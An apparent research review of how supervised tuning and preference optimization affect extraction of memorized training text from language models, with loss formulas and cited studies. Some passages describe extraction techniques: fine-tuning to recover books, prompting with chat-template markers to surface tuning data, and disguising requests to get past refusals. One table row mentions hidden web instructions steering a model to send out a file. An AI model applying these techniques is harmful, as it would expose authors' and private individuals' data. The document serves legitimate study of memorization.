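# Does preference optimization change how readily language models reveal memorized training data?

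## Memorized text and the stages of model training

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this from a huge collection of documents. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode some of those documents precisely enough that the model can reproduce them word for word, including phone numbers and copyrighted novels. A model at this stage is called a base model, and companies rarely offer one to the public as a chatbot. They tune it to follow instructions, first with example answers and then usually with judgments about which of two answers is better. The second kind of tuning is called preference optimization. Either kind can make memorized text harder or easier to extract.

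In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one pretrained and one ("Instruct") tuned for conversation, on passages from nine Project Gutenberg books. They prompted each version with 500 tokens of a book and compared its next 30 tokens with the 30 in the book. The pretrained version reached a perfect median similarity on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, while the Instruct version scored close to noise on all nine books. Tuned models tend to write something other than the book's text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, when given a plot summary, writes a passage that follows the plot but not the book's wording, and that it refuses when asked outright for a long verbatim excerpt.

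A second experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that tuning had not erased *Alice* from the weights. They briefly fine-tuned the Instruct version on passages from 43 other Gutenberg books, and its score on *Alice* rose back to about 90%. The new training set did not contain *Alice*, so the text must have been in the weights all along. Two books that reached Project Gutenberg after Llama's training cutoff stayed at the bottom, so the model had not simply become better at guessing old-fashioned prose.

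The size of the original drop is harder to interpret. The pretrained version received raw text, while the Instruct version received the same text inside a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Some of the drop may come from this difference in prompt format. The pretrained version is also not quite a base model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B went through some post-training before release. Finally, the recovered scores stayed below those of the pretrained version, so the experiment does not rule out some real loss of memorized text alongside the suppression.

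### Memorization, extraction and the prefix test

In the technical sense, a model has memorized a text if its weights give that specific text unusually high probability because the model trained on it. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time. After "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Llama 3.1 70B assigns very high probability to the next token of the first Harry Potter novel, then to the one after that, and a short snippet from the opening was enough to produce a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and the model wrote a different story with a few of the right names.

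Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text. Regurgitation is the verbatim or near-verbatim output of that text. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses the word whether or not anyone sought the text, while Lemley and Cooper reserve it for output that nobody sought. The wider sense is easier to work with because nobody can reliably infer a user's intention from a transcript.

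Successful extraction is evidence that a model has memorized a text, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it hasn't. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. They set the threshold for memorization using matched control text, a later novel by the same author that was absent from training. By that standard the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim, with 95% reliability, within 100,000 attempts. A company can reduce what comes out further with an output filter, a separate program that blocks replies before they reach the user and doesn't change the weights. Whether the weights still hold a text, whether it comes out in ordinary use, and whether it comes out under a determined attempt are therefore separate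 questions.

The standard test for memorized text is the prefix test, which the literature calls discoverable extraction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition in common use. Researchers split a training text into a prefix and a continuation, give the model the prefix, and have it pick the most probable token at every step. The continuation is extractable if the model produces it. For example, if a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces the digits when given the first four words, the number is extractable.

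Most studies now split a 100-token passage into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this format to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, moving the window forward ten characters at a time. According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is the shortest match researchers accept as evidence, because a shorter one may be a stock phrase. When Wikipedia continuations were ten tokens long, OLMo 2 32B completed passages absent from its training about a quarter as often as passages it had trained on.

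The book study also replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. For a passage $z$ with an $a$-token prefix and a $j$-token continuation, it is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1}),$$

the product of the probabilities that the model gives each token $z_t$ of the continuation after all the tokens before it. Such products shrink fast. If every one of 50 tokens has probability 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted at 0.1% or more, roughly one success in a thousand tries.

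Exact matching undercounts memorized text because it treats any small difference as a failure, such as a semicolon where the book has a comma or American spelling where the book has British. Near-exact tests therefore allow some edits, often counted as Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into the other. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation about 14% of the time, but it produces one of three close variants, including the exact one, at least 36% of the time. The most probable of the three is not the exact one, so the original prefix test would have missed this passage. In a sample of Wikipedia passages, 1.42% were extractable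 from OLMo 2 32B with exact matching and 2.57% with near-exact matching.

A further difficulty is that the prefix test suits models that continue documents, which is why the study of 200 books excluded chatbots. Comparing a base model with its tuned version requires applying the test to the tuned model as well, and that is the kind of model it fits worst.

### Why duplication and size matter

Text that appears many times in the training data is much more likely to be memorized. Each repetition lets training raise the probability of the same sequence again, whereas later updates may overwrite what the model learned from a passage that appeared once. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models trained on data containing duplicates generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data with the duplicates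 removed. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that memorization required non-trivial repetition at the scale of three billion parameters. Repetition probably explains much of the memorization of *Alice*, which exists in many copies online.

Larger models also memorize more. In the GPT-Neo family, Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share of a test set by 19 percentage points. They had loaded the set with duplicated text, so the trend is more informative than the absolute percentages. To check whether larger models were just guessing better, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which are similar in size but were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for the comparable GPT-Neo model. The pattern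 persists in newer models and in subtler forms of copying. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo-3-32B reproduces the logic of training code, in rewritten form, at rates 20–70% higher than the 7B version. The natural explanation is that a larger model has more capacity to fit particular passages, though Xiong and colleagues still list the cause as an open question.

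Models also reproduce more memorized text when given longer prompts. The largest GPT-Neo model in the 2022 study completed 33% of the test passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. Ma and colleagues used 500-token prompts, which favor extraction, so the Instruct version's near-zero score is more striking.

### What each training stage puts into the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. Leakage depends on how a given text contributes to the loss. If the loss includes the text's own tokens, each update directly changes the probability the model assigns to them. A text can also contribute indirectly, as a prompt the model responds to or as the source of a score.

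The pretraining loss includes every token of every document. It is the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens, so it falls to zero only if the model predicts each document perfectly. No later stage trains the model as directly on as much text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss and changes the data. The base model now trains on pairs of a prompt and a good response, which people or other models have written. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a description of a software toolkit for tuning models, calls it training the model to mimic the expected responses. For one pair,

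$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities they produce. The prompt is $x$, and the response is $y$, which is $T$ tokens long; $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. The loss has one term for each response token. The prompt usually serves only as context, although some training code includes its tokens in the loss too.

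The next stages belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model that engineers retrain to output a single score. Its data are comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a person's choice between them. The loss for one comparison is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $r_\phi(x,y)$ for its score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead in score. All of this text passes through the reward model as input, and no term asks any model to predict its tokens. The weights of the language model itself do not change at this stage.

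They change in the next one, for which early RLHF mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes its own response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable and those of worse ones less so, in small steps. A KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is, on average over the model's own responses,

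$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \rho(y),$$

in which $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The preference data reach the language model only through the score. The tokens in the loss are ones that the model has just written, which might of course include a memorized passage. One early recipe is an exception: Ouyang and colleagues, in the InstructGPT work of 2022, also tried mixing pretraining text back in at this stage, and that text did enter token by token.

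Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

The symbols keep their meanings, except that $\beta$ now scales the comparison between the two responses. Each ratio $\rho$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point on one response, and the loss falls as the preferred response's ratio grows relative to the rejected one's. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so every token in both responses contributes to the loss, with opposite signs for the two responses. Unlike in PPO, text that a human annotator wrote or chose acts directly on the language model's weights. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) uses this by putting a memorized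 passage in the rejected slot and a paraphrase in the preferred one.

IPO is closely related to DPO and trains on the same text, but it uses a different loss. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, however wide it already is. IPO sets a target for the gap and penalises the squared distance from it, so overshooting is penalised as much as falling short by the same amount.

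Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of human preferences to determine the reward. The program checks each response, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. The rest of the training is largely the same as in RLHF: the model writes responses, an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the weights, and a KL penalty often limits how much the model changes. The reference answer is used only for the check, so its text does not enter the loss.

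| Stage | Text whose own tokens enter the loss | Text that enters only as a prompt or through a score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All documents | None |
| SFT | Example responses | Prompts, in most set-ups |
| Reward modelling | None | Prompts, both responses and the human choice, all within the reward model |
| PPO with a KL penalty | The model's own responses | Prompts; preference data, through the reward model's score |
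| DPO and IPO | Preferred and rejected responses | Prompts |
| RLVR | The model's own responses | Prompts; reference answers and tests, through the check |

The right-hand column suggests lower risk but does not guarantee it. Xiong and colleagues summarise a code completion experiment in which text memorized during fine-tuning mostly persisted through RLHF, but the researchers found minimal evidence that the model memorized the reward model's data or the reinforcement learning prompts. However, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that training data from reinforcement learning can resurface, as SFT data can.

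### Whose text, and how someone seeks it

Each training stage uses text from different people. Pretraining data come from authors and from anyone whose details are on the web, while SFT data may come from a company's contractors or customers. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) observed in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that alignment may make a model less likely to produce some content without removing that content from the model, and that the data used for alignment can also be memorized. A finding that tuning "reduces leakage" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whose text it concerns and how hard someone tried to extract it. The table below gives examples of each combination.

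| Text at risk | Ordinary use | Direct request | Determined attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A request for a short story brings back a paragraph of a published novel | A user pastes the opening of the novel and asks for the rest | Someone fine-tunes the model, or samples from it thousands of times, to recover the novel |
| SFT text | An answer repeats a customer's details from an example response | A user types the start of a training example and asks for its ending | Someone samples systematically to rebuild the tuning set |
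| Preference data | A reply repeats an annotator's preferred answer | A user enters a prompt from the comparison set and asks for the original answers | Someone uses membership inference, which judges from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data |
| Text in the conversation | A reply to one person includes a phone number from another person's email | A user asks for the contents of a confidential file that the model has open | Instructions hidden in a web page direct the model to send the file elsewhere |

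The bottom row differs from the others because it concerns text in the prompt, such as a phone number that someone typed a minute ago. A model can repeat this text without having memorized it. Cooper makes the same point with a chatbot told to repeat the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, whose output matches the book only because the model copied its instructions. Whether a model passes on text from the prompt depends on how tuning has shaped its behaviour, and a prefix test on pretraining text cannot measure that.

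Ma and colleagues' experiment with *Alice* belongs entirely in the top row. Pasting 500 tokens of the book into the Instruct version amounts to a direct request, and it failed. Fine-tuning on other books was a determined attempt that required fairly few resources, and it succeeded.

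## What the training objectives predict

The mathematics of RLHF gives some reason to expect what happened with *Alice*, where tuning stopped the model from reproducing the text but left it in the weights. It also gives reasons to expect more copying in other cases, because tuning works through several mechanisms at once and they don't all have the same effect on copying.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

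RLHF trades reward against the KL penalty, whose strength $\beta$ acts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, as a price on movement away from the starting model. For any single prompt the trade has an exact best answer:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The tuned probability of a response is its starting probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

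*EXACT* (2026) credits the formula to Rafailov and colleagues and derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, but it can also be derived without one. Adding a small amount of probability to response $y$ raises the expected reward by $r(x,y)$ per unit and the KL penalty by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta$ per unit. At the optimum, the difference between the two must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability from one response to another would improve the objective. So $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

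Suppose the starting model copies a memorized passage with probability 0.6 on some prompt and paraphrases it with probability 0.4, and that the reward for copying is 1 lower than the reward for paraphrasing. The odds of copying start at 1.5, and training multiplies them by $e^{-1/\beta}$. The probability of copying falls to about 0.36 with $\beta = 1$ and below 0.0001 with $\beta = 0.1$. If the two rewards are equal, the probability stays at 0.6 for any $\beta$. If the reward for copying is 1 higher, the probability rises to about 0.80 with $\beta = 1$.

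The formula has no term for memorization. Raters who judge answers on accuracy and tone may not consider whether a paragraph came from a book, and in that case the optimum does not change how often the model copies. The formula also never reduces a probability to zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model in the example still copies the passage about once in 15,000 responses. An ordinary user is unlikely to see it, but someone who draws 10,000 samples has a roughly even chance of seeing it at least once.

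According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), RLHF and RLVR have the same optimum. PPO approximates this optimum, and DPO targets it by using its formula to write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and some drop the KL penalty. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that the risk to text used in the reinforcement learning stage depends largely on the training settings.

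### Prompts unlike those in training

The optimum applies to each prompt separately, but the tuning set contains only some prompts, mostly questions and instructions inside a chat template. It probably doesn't include fifty tokens from the middle of a web page, so no term of the objective directly measures how the model continues them. That includes the KL penalty, which the trainer computes on responses to the tuning prompts. Any change in how the model continues such a passage is a side effect of updating weights that all prompts share.

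Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approximate the side effect that one training step on prompt A has on the model's output at prompt B as the product of three factors: the push that the loss exerts on the output at A, the similarity of A and B, and a term for the model's current probabilities at B. Similarity means the overlap between the weight changes that would alter the output at A and those that would alter it at B. In their example with handwritten digits, a step that teaches a network to label one image "4" also raises the probability of "4" for other fours and, slightly, for nines, which look similar. It hardly affects dissimilar digits. The analysis assumes that these relative similarities stay fairly stable during training.

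A chat request for the first chapter of a novel resembles the tuning data much more than a raw excerpt does. In the prefix test, a tuned model may therefore reproduce about as much memorized text as its base model when both receive a raw excerpt, but much less when the same excerpt is inside a chat template. This is why the mixed prompt formats in the *Alice* comparison are a problem.

The similarity a network computes between responses can differ from what a human reader would expect. Ren and Sutherland found that responses written by ChatGPT counted as very similar to one another whatever their topic, and that SFT raises the probability of giving one question's training answer to an unrelated question. Changes in style could therefore spread to more prompts than changes in content, so the prediction that responses to raw prompts barely change is weak.

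### Sharpening

Even if no rater cares about copying, tuning may change its frequency by sharpening, which moves probability towards outputs that were already likely. A passage of 50 memorized tokens, each with probability 0.9, comes out in full only about 0.5% of the time. If each token has a single alternative at 0.1, squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them raises each memorized token to $0.81/(0.81+0.01) \approx 0.988$. The full passage then appears about 54% of the time, so a modest change at each token makes the whole passage about a hundred times more likely.

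The effect reverses when the memorized token is less likely than the competing token. If their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the memorized token's probability falls to $0.16/(0.16+0.36) \approx 0.31$, and a run of ten such tokens becomes about 14 times less likely. Sharpening should therefore make well-memorized passages easier to extract by sampling and weakly memorized ones harder.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, detects neither change, because squaring the probabilities never alters which token ranks first. The original prefix test therefore finds the first passage extractable both before and after sharpening, and the second not extractable either time. The test can miss even a very large change. If 49 tokens have probability 0.9 and one has 0.4, sharpening raises the probability of the whole text from about 0.2% to about 17%, but the test classes the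 text as not extractable in both cases. Halving the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, has exactly the same effect as squaring, so a user who controls that setting can sharpen a base model without any tuning.

One cause of sharpening may be that people like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, treat the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimum gives

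$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Any positive $\alpha$ sharpens the starting distribution, and $\alpha = \beta$ squares it, as in the example. Evidence that $\alpha$ is positive comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in a public preference dataset, where both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the response with the higher probability under a base model more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These fits used average log-probability per token and the dataset's own rating scale, so the estimates cannot be used directly in the exponent for a given training run. They support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size.

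Memorized text has high probability under the base model by definition, so a typicality bonus based on that probability would favour it over a paraphrase. This seems plausible for a famous speech but not for a stranger's phone number, which a rater would not find familiar just because the model had memorized it.

The same experiments suggest that sharpening depends on how the prompt is worded. Five direct requests for a joke about coffee produced the same joke each time, while a single request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, its stated probabilities closely matched the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus, although direct requests kept producing California and Texas. Across their creative writing tests, prompts that asked for probabilities recovered about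 two thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the pretraining distribution evidently survives tuning and can be brought out by rewording the prompt.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

If tuning sharpens a model, its outputs should become less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage where this happens in Olmo 3, a 7B model whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

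| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, tuned to reason before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, tuned to answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning straight from the base model | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss occurred during SFT, before any preference optimization. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to data. Think's SFT examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider mix. Instruct's SFT also started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so its smaller loss partly reflects a recovery from Think's larger one. DPO caused little further loss in Think, perhaps because little remained to lose. Researchers who compare only a base model with a finished chat model could easily attribute an effect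 of SFT to DPO or RLHF.

It is less clear how far this applies to memorized text. SFT can make outputs uniform by teaching a new style rather than by strengthening what the base model already favoured. The diversity that fell was also diversity of meaning. On a story-writing task, Think's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Verbatim copying needs the same words in the same order, so a fall in diversity of meaning is poor evidence that copying has increased. The RL stage is more suggestive, because it made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks.

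Some of the lost variety also came from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct programs on HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, 83% remained.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly different order of events. SFT and DPO spread a model's internal representations over more dimensions, while RLVR contracted them and made the model's outputs less diverse. The findings on SFT are compatible, since a network can use more internal dimensions and still give similar answers. The disagreement on RLVR is more substantial, because in Olmo 3 it slightly raised diversity in Think and lowered it in Instruct. Its effect therefore seems to depend on the model's state after SFT and DPO.

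### Helpfulness, refusal and the change of format

Raters prefer answers that do what the user asked. When a user asks for the text of a public-domain poem, the exact text is the best answer, so preference optimization should make copying more likely. The increase may be large where the base model has memorized the text but does not respond to the prompt as a request. A base model given "Please write out the Gettysburg Address" may continue with another homework question, because such lines often appear in lists on the web. Tuning lets users get the speech by asking for it in ordinary language. This mechanism predicts more copying when users ask for a text directly, and no particular change when the prompt is a raw excerpt.

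If raters or company guidelines favour refusing to reproduce a copyrighted novel or give out a private address, copying receives a lower reward than refusing, and the training objective shifts probability towards refusal. This effect depends on the model recognising what is being requested. GPT-4o refuses an outright request for a long excerpt, but it may not refuse when the excerpt comes up in the middle of another task. Within the same model, rewarding helpfulness can therefore make copying more likely on some prompts, while rewarding refusal makes it less likely on others.

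A third mechanism reduces copying without any preference for or against it. A chat model learns to answer a prompt rather than continue it as a base model would. Given the opening of a novel, it may name the book or summarize it instead of reciting the next lines. This change begins in SFT, where every example is an answer, so SFT lowers the probability of copying before preference optimization rescales it.

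Although the chat template makes a model less likely to continue a pasted novel, it can make the model more likely to reproduce SFT examples, because developers generally introduce the template's markers only during tuning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* uses this effect by prompting with only the markers that open a user's turn. OLMo 2 13B responded with, among many other things, an arithmetic problem that matched one in its SFT data except for the incorrect multiple-choice options.

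The probability that a model copies a text verbatim is the probability that it starts to continue the text multiplied by the probability that it then completes it word for word. Refusal and the change of format mostly affect whether the model starts, while sharpening affects the whole continuation. Suppose a base model always continues a given excerpt and completes it word for word 0.5% of the time. After tuning, it continues the excerpt in only 5% of responses, but sharpening has raised the chance that it then completes the excerpt to 54%. The overall rate is now 2.7%, about five times higher. Greedy decoding would suggest that the rate had fallen, because the most probable response is now a comment on the passage. A person who can write the first words of the model's reply, forcing it to continue, can extract the excerpt close to 54% of the time.

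These numbers are invented, but their structure shows how to distinguish the mechanisms. If refusal causes a drop in copying, the transcripts will contain refusals, and disguising the request should bring the text back. If the format causes it, the transcripts will show the model answering the prompt as if it were a question, and supplying the start of the continuation should bring the text back. If the model has lost the stored text, neither change should recover it.

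### How DPO can lower both responses

Training a model to refuse can make it refuse less often. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If both start at −10 and training lowers the preferred response to −12 and the rejected one to −16, the gap grows from 0 to 4 and the loss falls. Razin and colleagues call this drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be harmless variants or something much worse.

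They reproduced the effect with one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell at one point from 0.99 to 0.03, and mostly variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. They attribute this to similar responses sharing internal features, so that making the rejected response less likely does the same to the preferred one. Removing the pairs whose responses the model represented most similarly prevented the collapse in refusals. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the effect extends beyond the training pairs, with both preferred and rejected responses in a held-out test set also becoming much less likely after DPO.

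Ren and Sutherland explain where much of the probability goes. A model turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them. When training pushes one token down, the gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token's score rises the most, and after rescaling the less likely tokens lose probability. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and one large step (a step size of 1) pushes down the last, the probabilities become about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The two middle tokens become less likely even though neither was part of the comparison. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their experiments with small open models, the log-probability of the top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while almost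 every other response they tracked became less likely.

The effect is worst when the rejected response was already improbable, as it often is when another model or a person wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO tends to work better on pairs sampled from the model itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an optimizer that avoids them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the model currently implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often.

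DPO can make a preferred response less likely than it was before tuning, so training on preference data does not guarantee that the model memorizes it. But this drop in likelihood does not rule out leakage. Razin and colleagues also saw it under IPO, and Pappu and colleagues found that IPO led to more regurgitation of preference data than RLHF did. For pretraining text, squeezing would strengthen memorization, at least on prompts close to the tuning data, because the top-ranked token in a well-memorized passage is usually the memorized one. ParaPO has the opposite effect because it uses the memorized passage itself as the rejected response, which pushes its likelihood down.

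### How much text a reward can carry

A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information, and a human choice between two responses supplies at most one. Conveying the number would therefore take at least 33 comparisons even if every comparison were about the number, and real comparisons concern whole answers. In addition, reinforcement learning can reward the right digits only after the model has written them, which a model guessing at random would do about once in ten billion attempts.

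*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the same reasoning to whole training runs. Supervised training provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO provide a roughly constant amount per response, regardless of its length. One of the company's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt.

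Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few parameters a model needs to adjust to learn from such training. They froze all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct except for 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes, the size of 26 characters of plain text. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT 84%. They attribute the gap to SFT treating every token of an example as worth learning, including incidental ones, whereas a reward identifies what matters for the task. Those incidental details are what put privacy at risk. However, the experiment shows only how few parameters reinforcement learning needs, and a run that adjusts billions of weights has room to absorb more.

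A small number of bits can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's essay, argues that rewards are effective because all their bits are about the task, but that they cannot teach anything that requires very many bits, such as a language from scratch. Learning an unseen novel would take a huge number of bits, while learning to paraphrase instead of reciting takes few. Bringing out a novel the model has already memorized also takes few, since picking one passage out of a thousand requires only about ten bits. The limited information in rewards therefore keeps the model from learning text that only the reward model has seen, but it does not prevent training from bringing out memorized pretraining text.

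This argument has weak points even for reward data. The total information is not negligible, since 320,000 bits could in principle encode more than 9,000 phone numbers. Training doesn't teach the model those numbers because an ordinary reward does not depend on their digits. But if a reward model had memorized a particular string and scored it highly, training could in principle lead the language model to that string in small steps. Prompts can also be learned when a model restates a problem before solving it, because the prompt's words become part of the response and training can reinforce them. This may partly explain why *Extracting alignment data in open models* could recover reinforcement learning prompts.

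SFT and DPO train the language model directly on the text of their examples. A DPO label is also a single bit, but the loss includes the responses' tokens as well. The same customer email is therefore at greater risk in an SFT example or a DPO response than in a reward model's training set.

| Mechanism | Predicted effect on copying | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that disfavours copying | Down on prompts like those in tuning, and further down with a weaker KL penalty | Copying becomes rare but still turns up in large samples |
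| Distance from the tuning prompts | Little change on raw excerpts | The same passage drops in a chat template and holds steady as raw text |
| Sharpening | Up for passages whose memorized tokens lead, down where they trail | Passage probabilities spread apart while greedy results stay the same |
| Helpfulness | Up on direct requests | Plain requests succeed more often than with the base model, with no similar rise on raw excerpts |
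| Refusal | Down on requests the model recognises | Transcripts contain refusals, and a disguised request brings the text back |
| Change of format | Down for pretraining text, up for tuning text | The model comments on a passage, and continues it when given the first words of the reply |
| Likelihood displacement in DPO | Down for both responses in a pair, up for the likeliest alternative | Both log-probabilities fall while the gap between them grows |
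| Low information in rewards | Little new memorization of text that only the reward model sees | Planted text surfaces after SFT or DPO but not after use in reward modelling |

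## How to compare leakage before and after tuning

All of these predictions concern how a model differs before and after tuning. The simplest way to measure the difference is to give both versions the same prompt and count the copies of training data in their outputs. This method can show a large drop even if tuning has only changed how the model responds to a prompt.

### One prompt, two tests

Suppose a researcher enters the first 50 tokens of a news article. A base model receives only those tokens, so the natural next token is the article's 51st. A chat model normally receives them inside its template, which adds a marker after the excerpt to open the assistant's turn. The article in the pretraining data has no such marker in the middle. The test on the base model measures $\Pr(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prefix})$, while the test on the chat model measures $\Pr(\text{continuation}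 \mid \text{prefix, assistant marker})$.

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the true continuations of web passages with and without the chat template, using tuned versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The template substantially lowered measured memorization for every model and every prefix length. Both measurements used the same weights, so the entire drop came from the format.

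The remedy is to vary the weights and the format separately. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, does this by running base and tuned versions with and without the template. For memorization, running the base model with the template is less informative than the other three combinations. The result is hard to interpret because the base model has usually not learned what the template's markers mean.

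| Comparison | What differs | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and tuned model, both on raw text | Weights | Tuning made the continuation less likely, at least after a raw excerpt |
| Tuned model on raw text and in its template | Format | The model answers the excerpt instead of continuing it |
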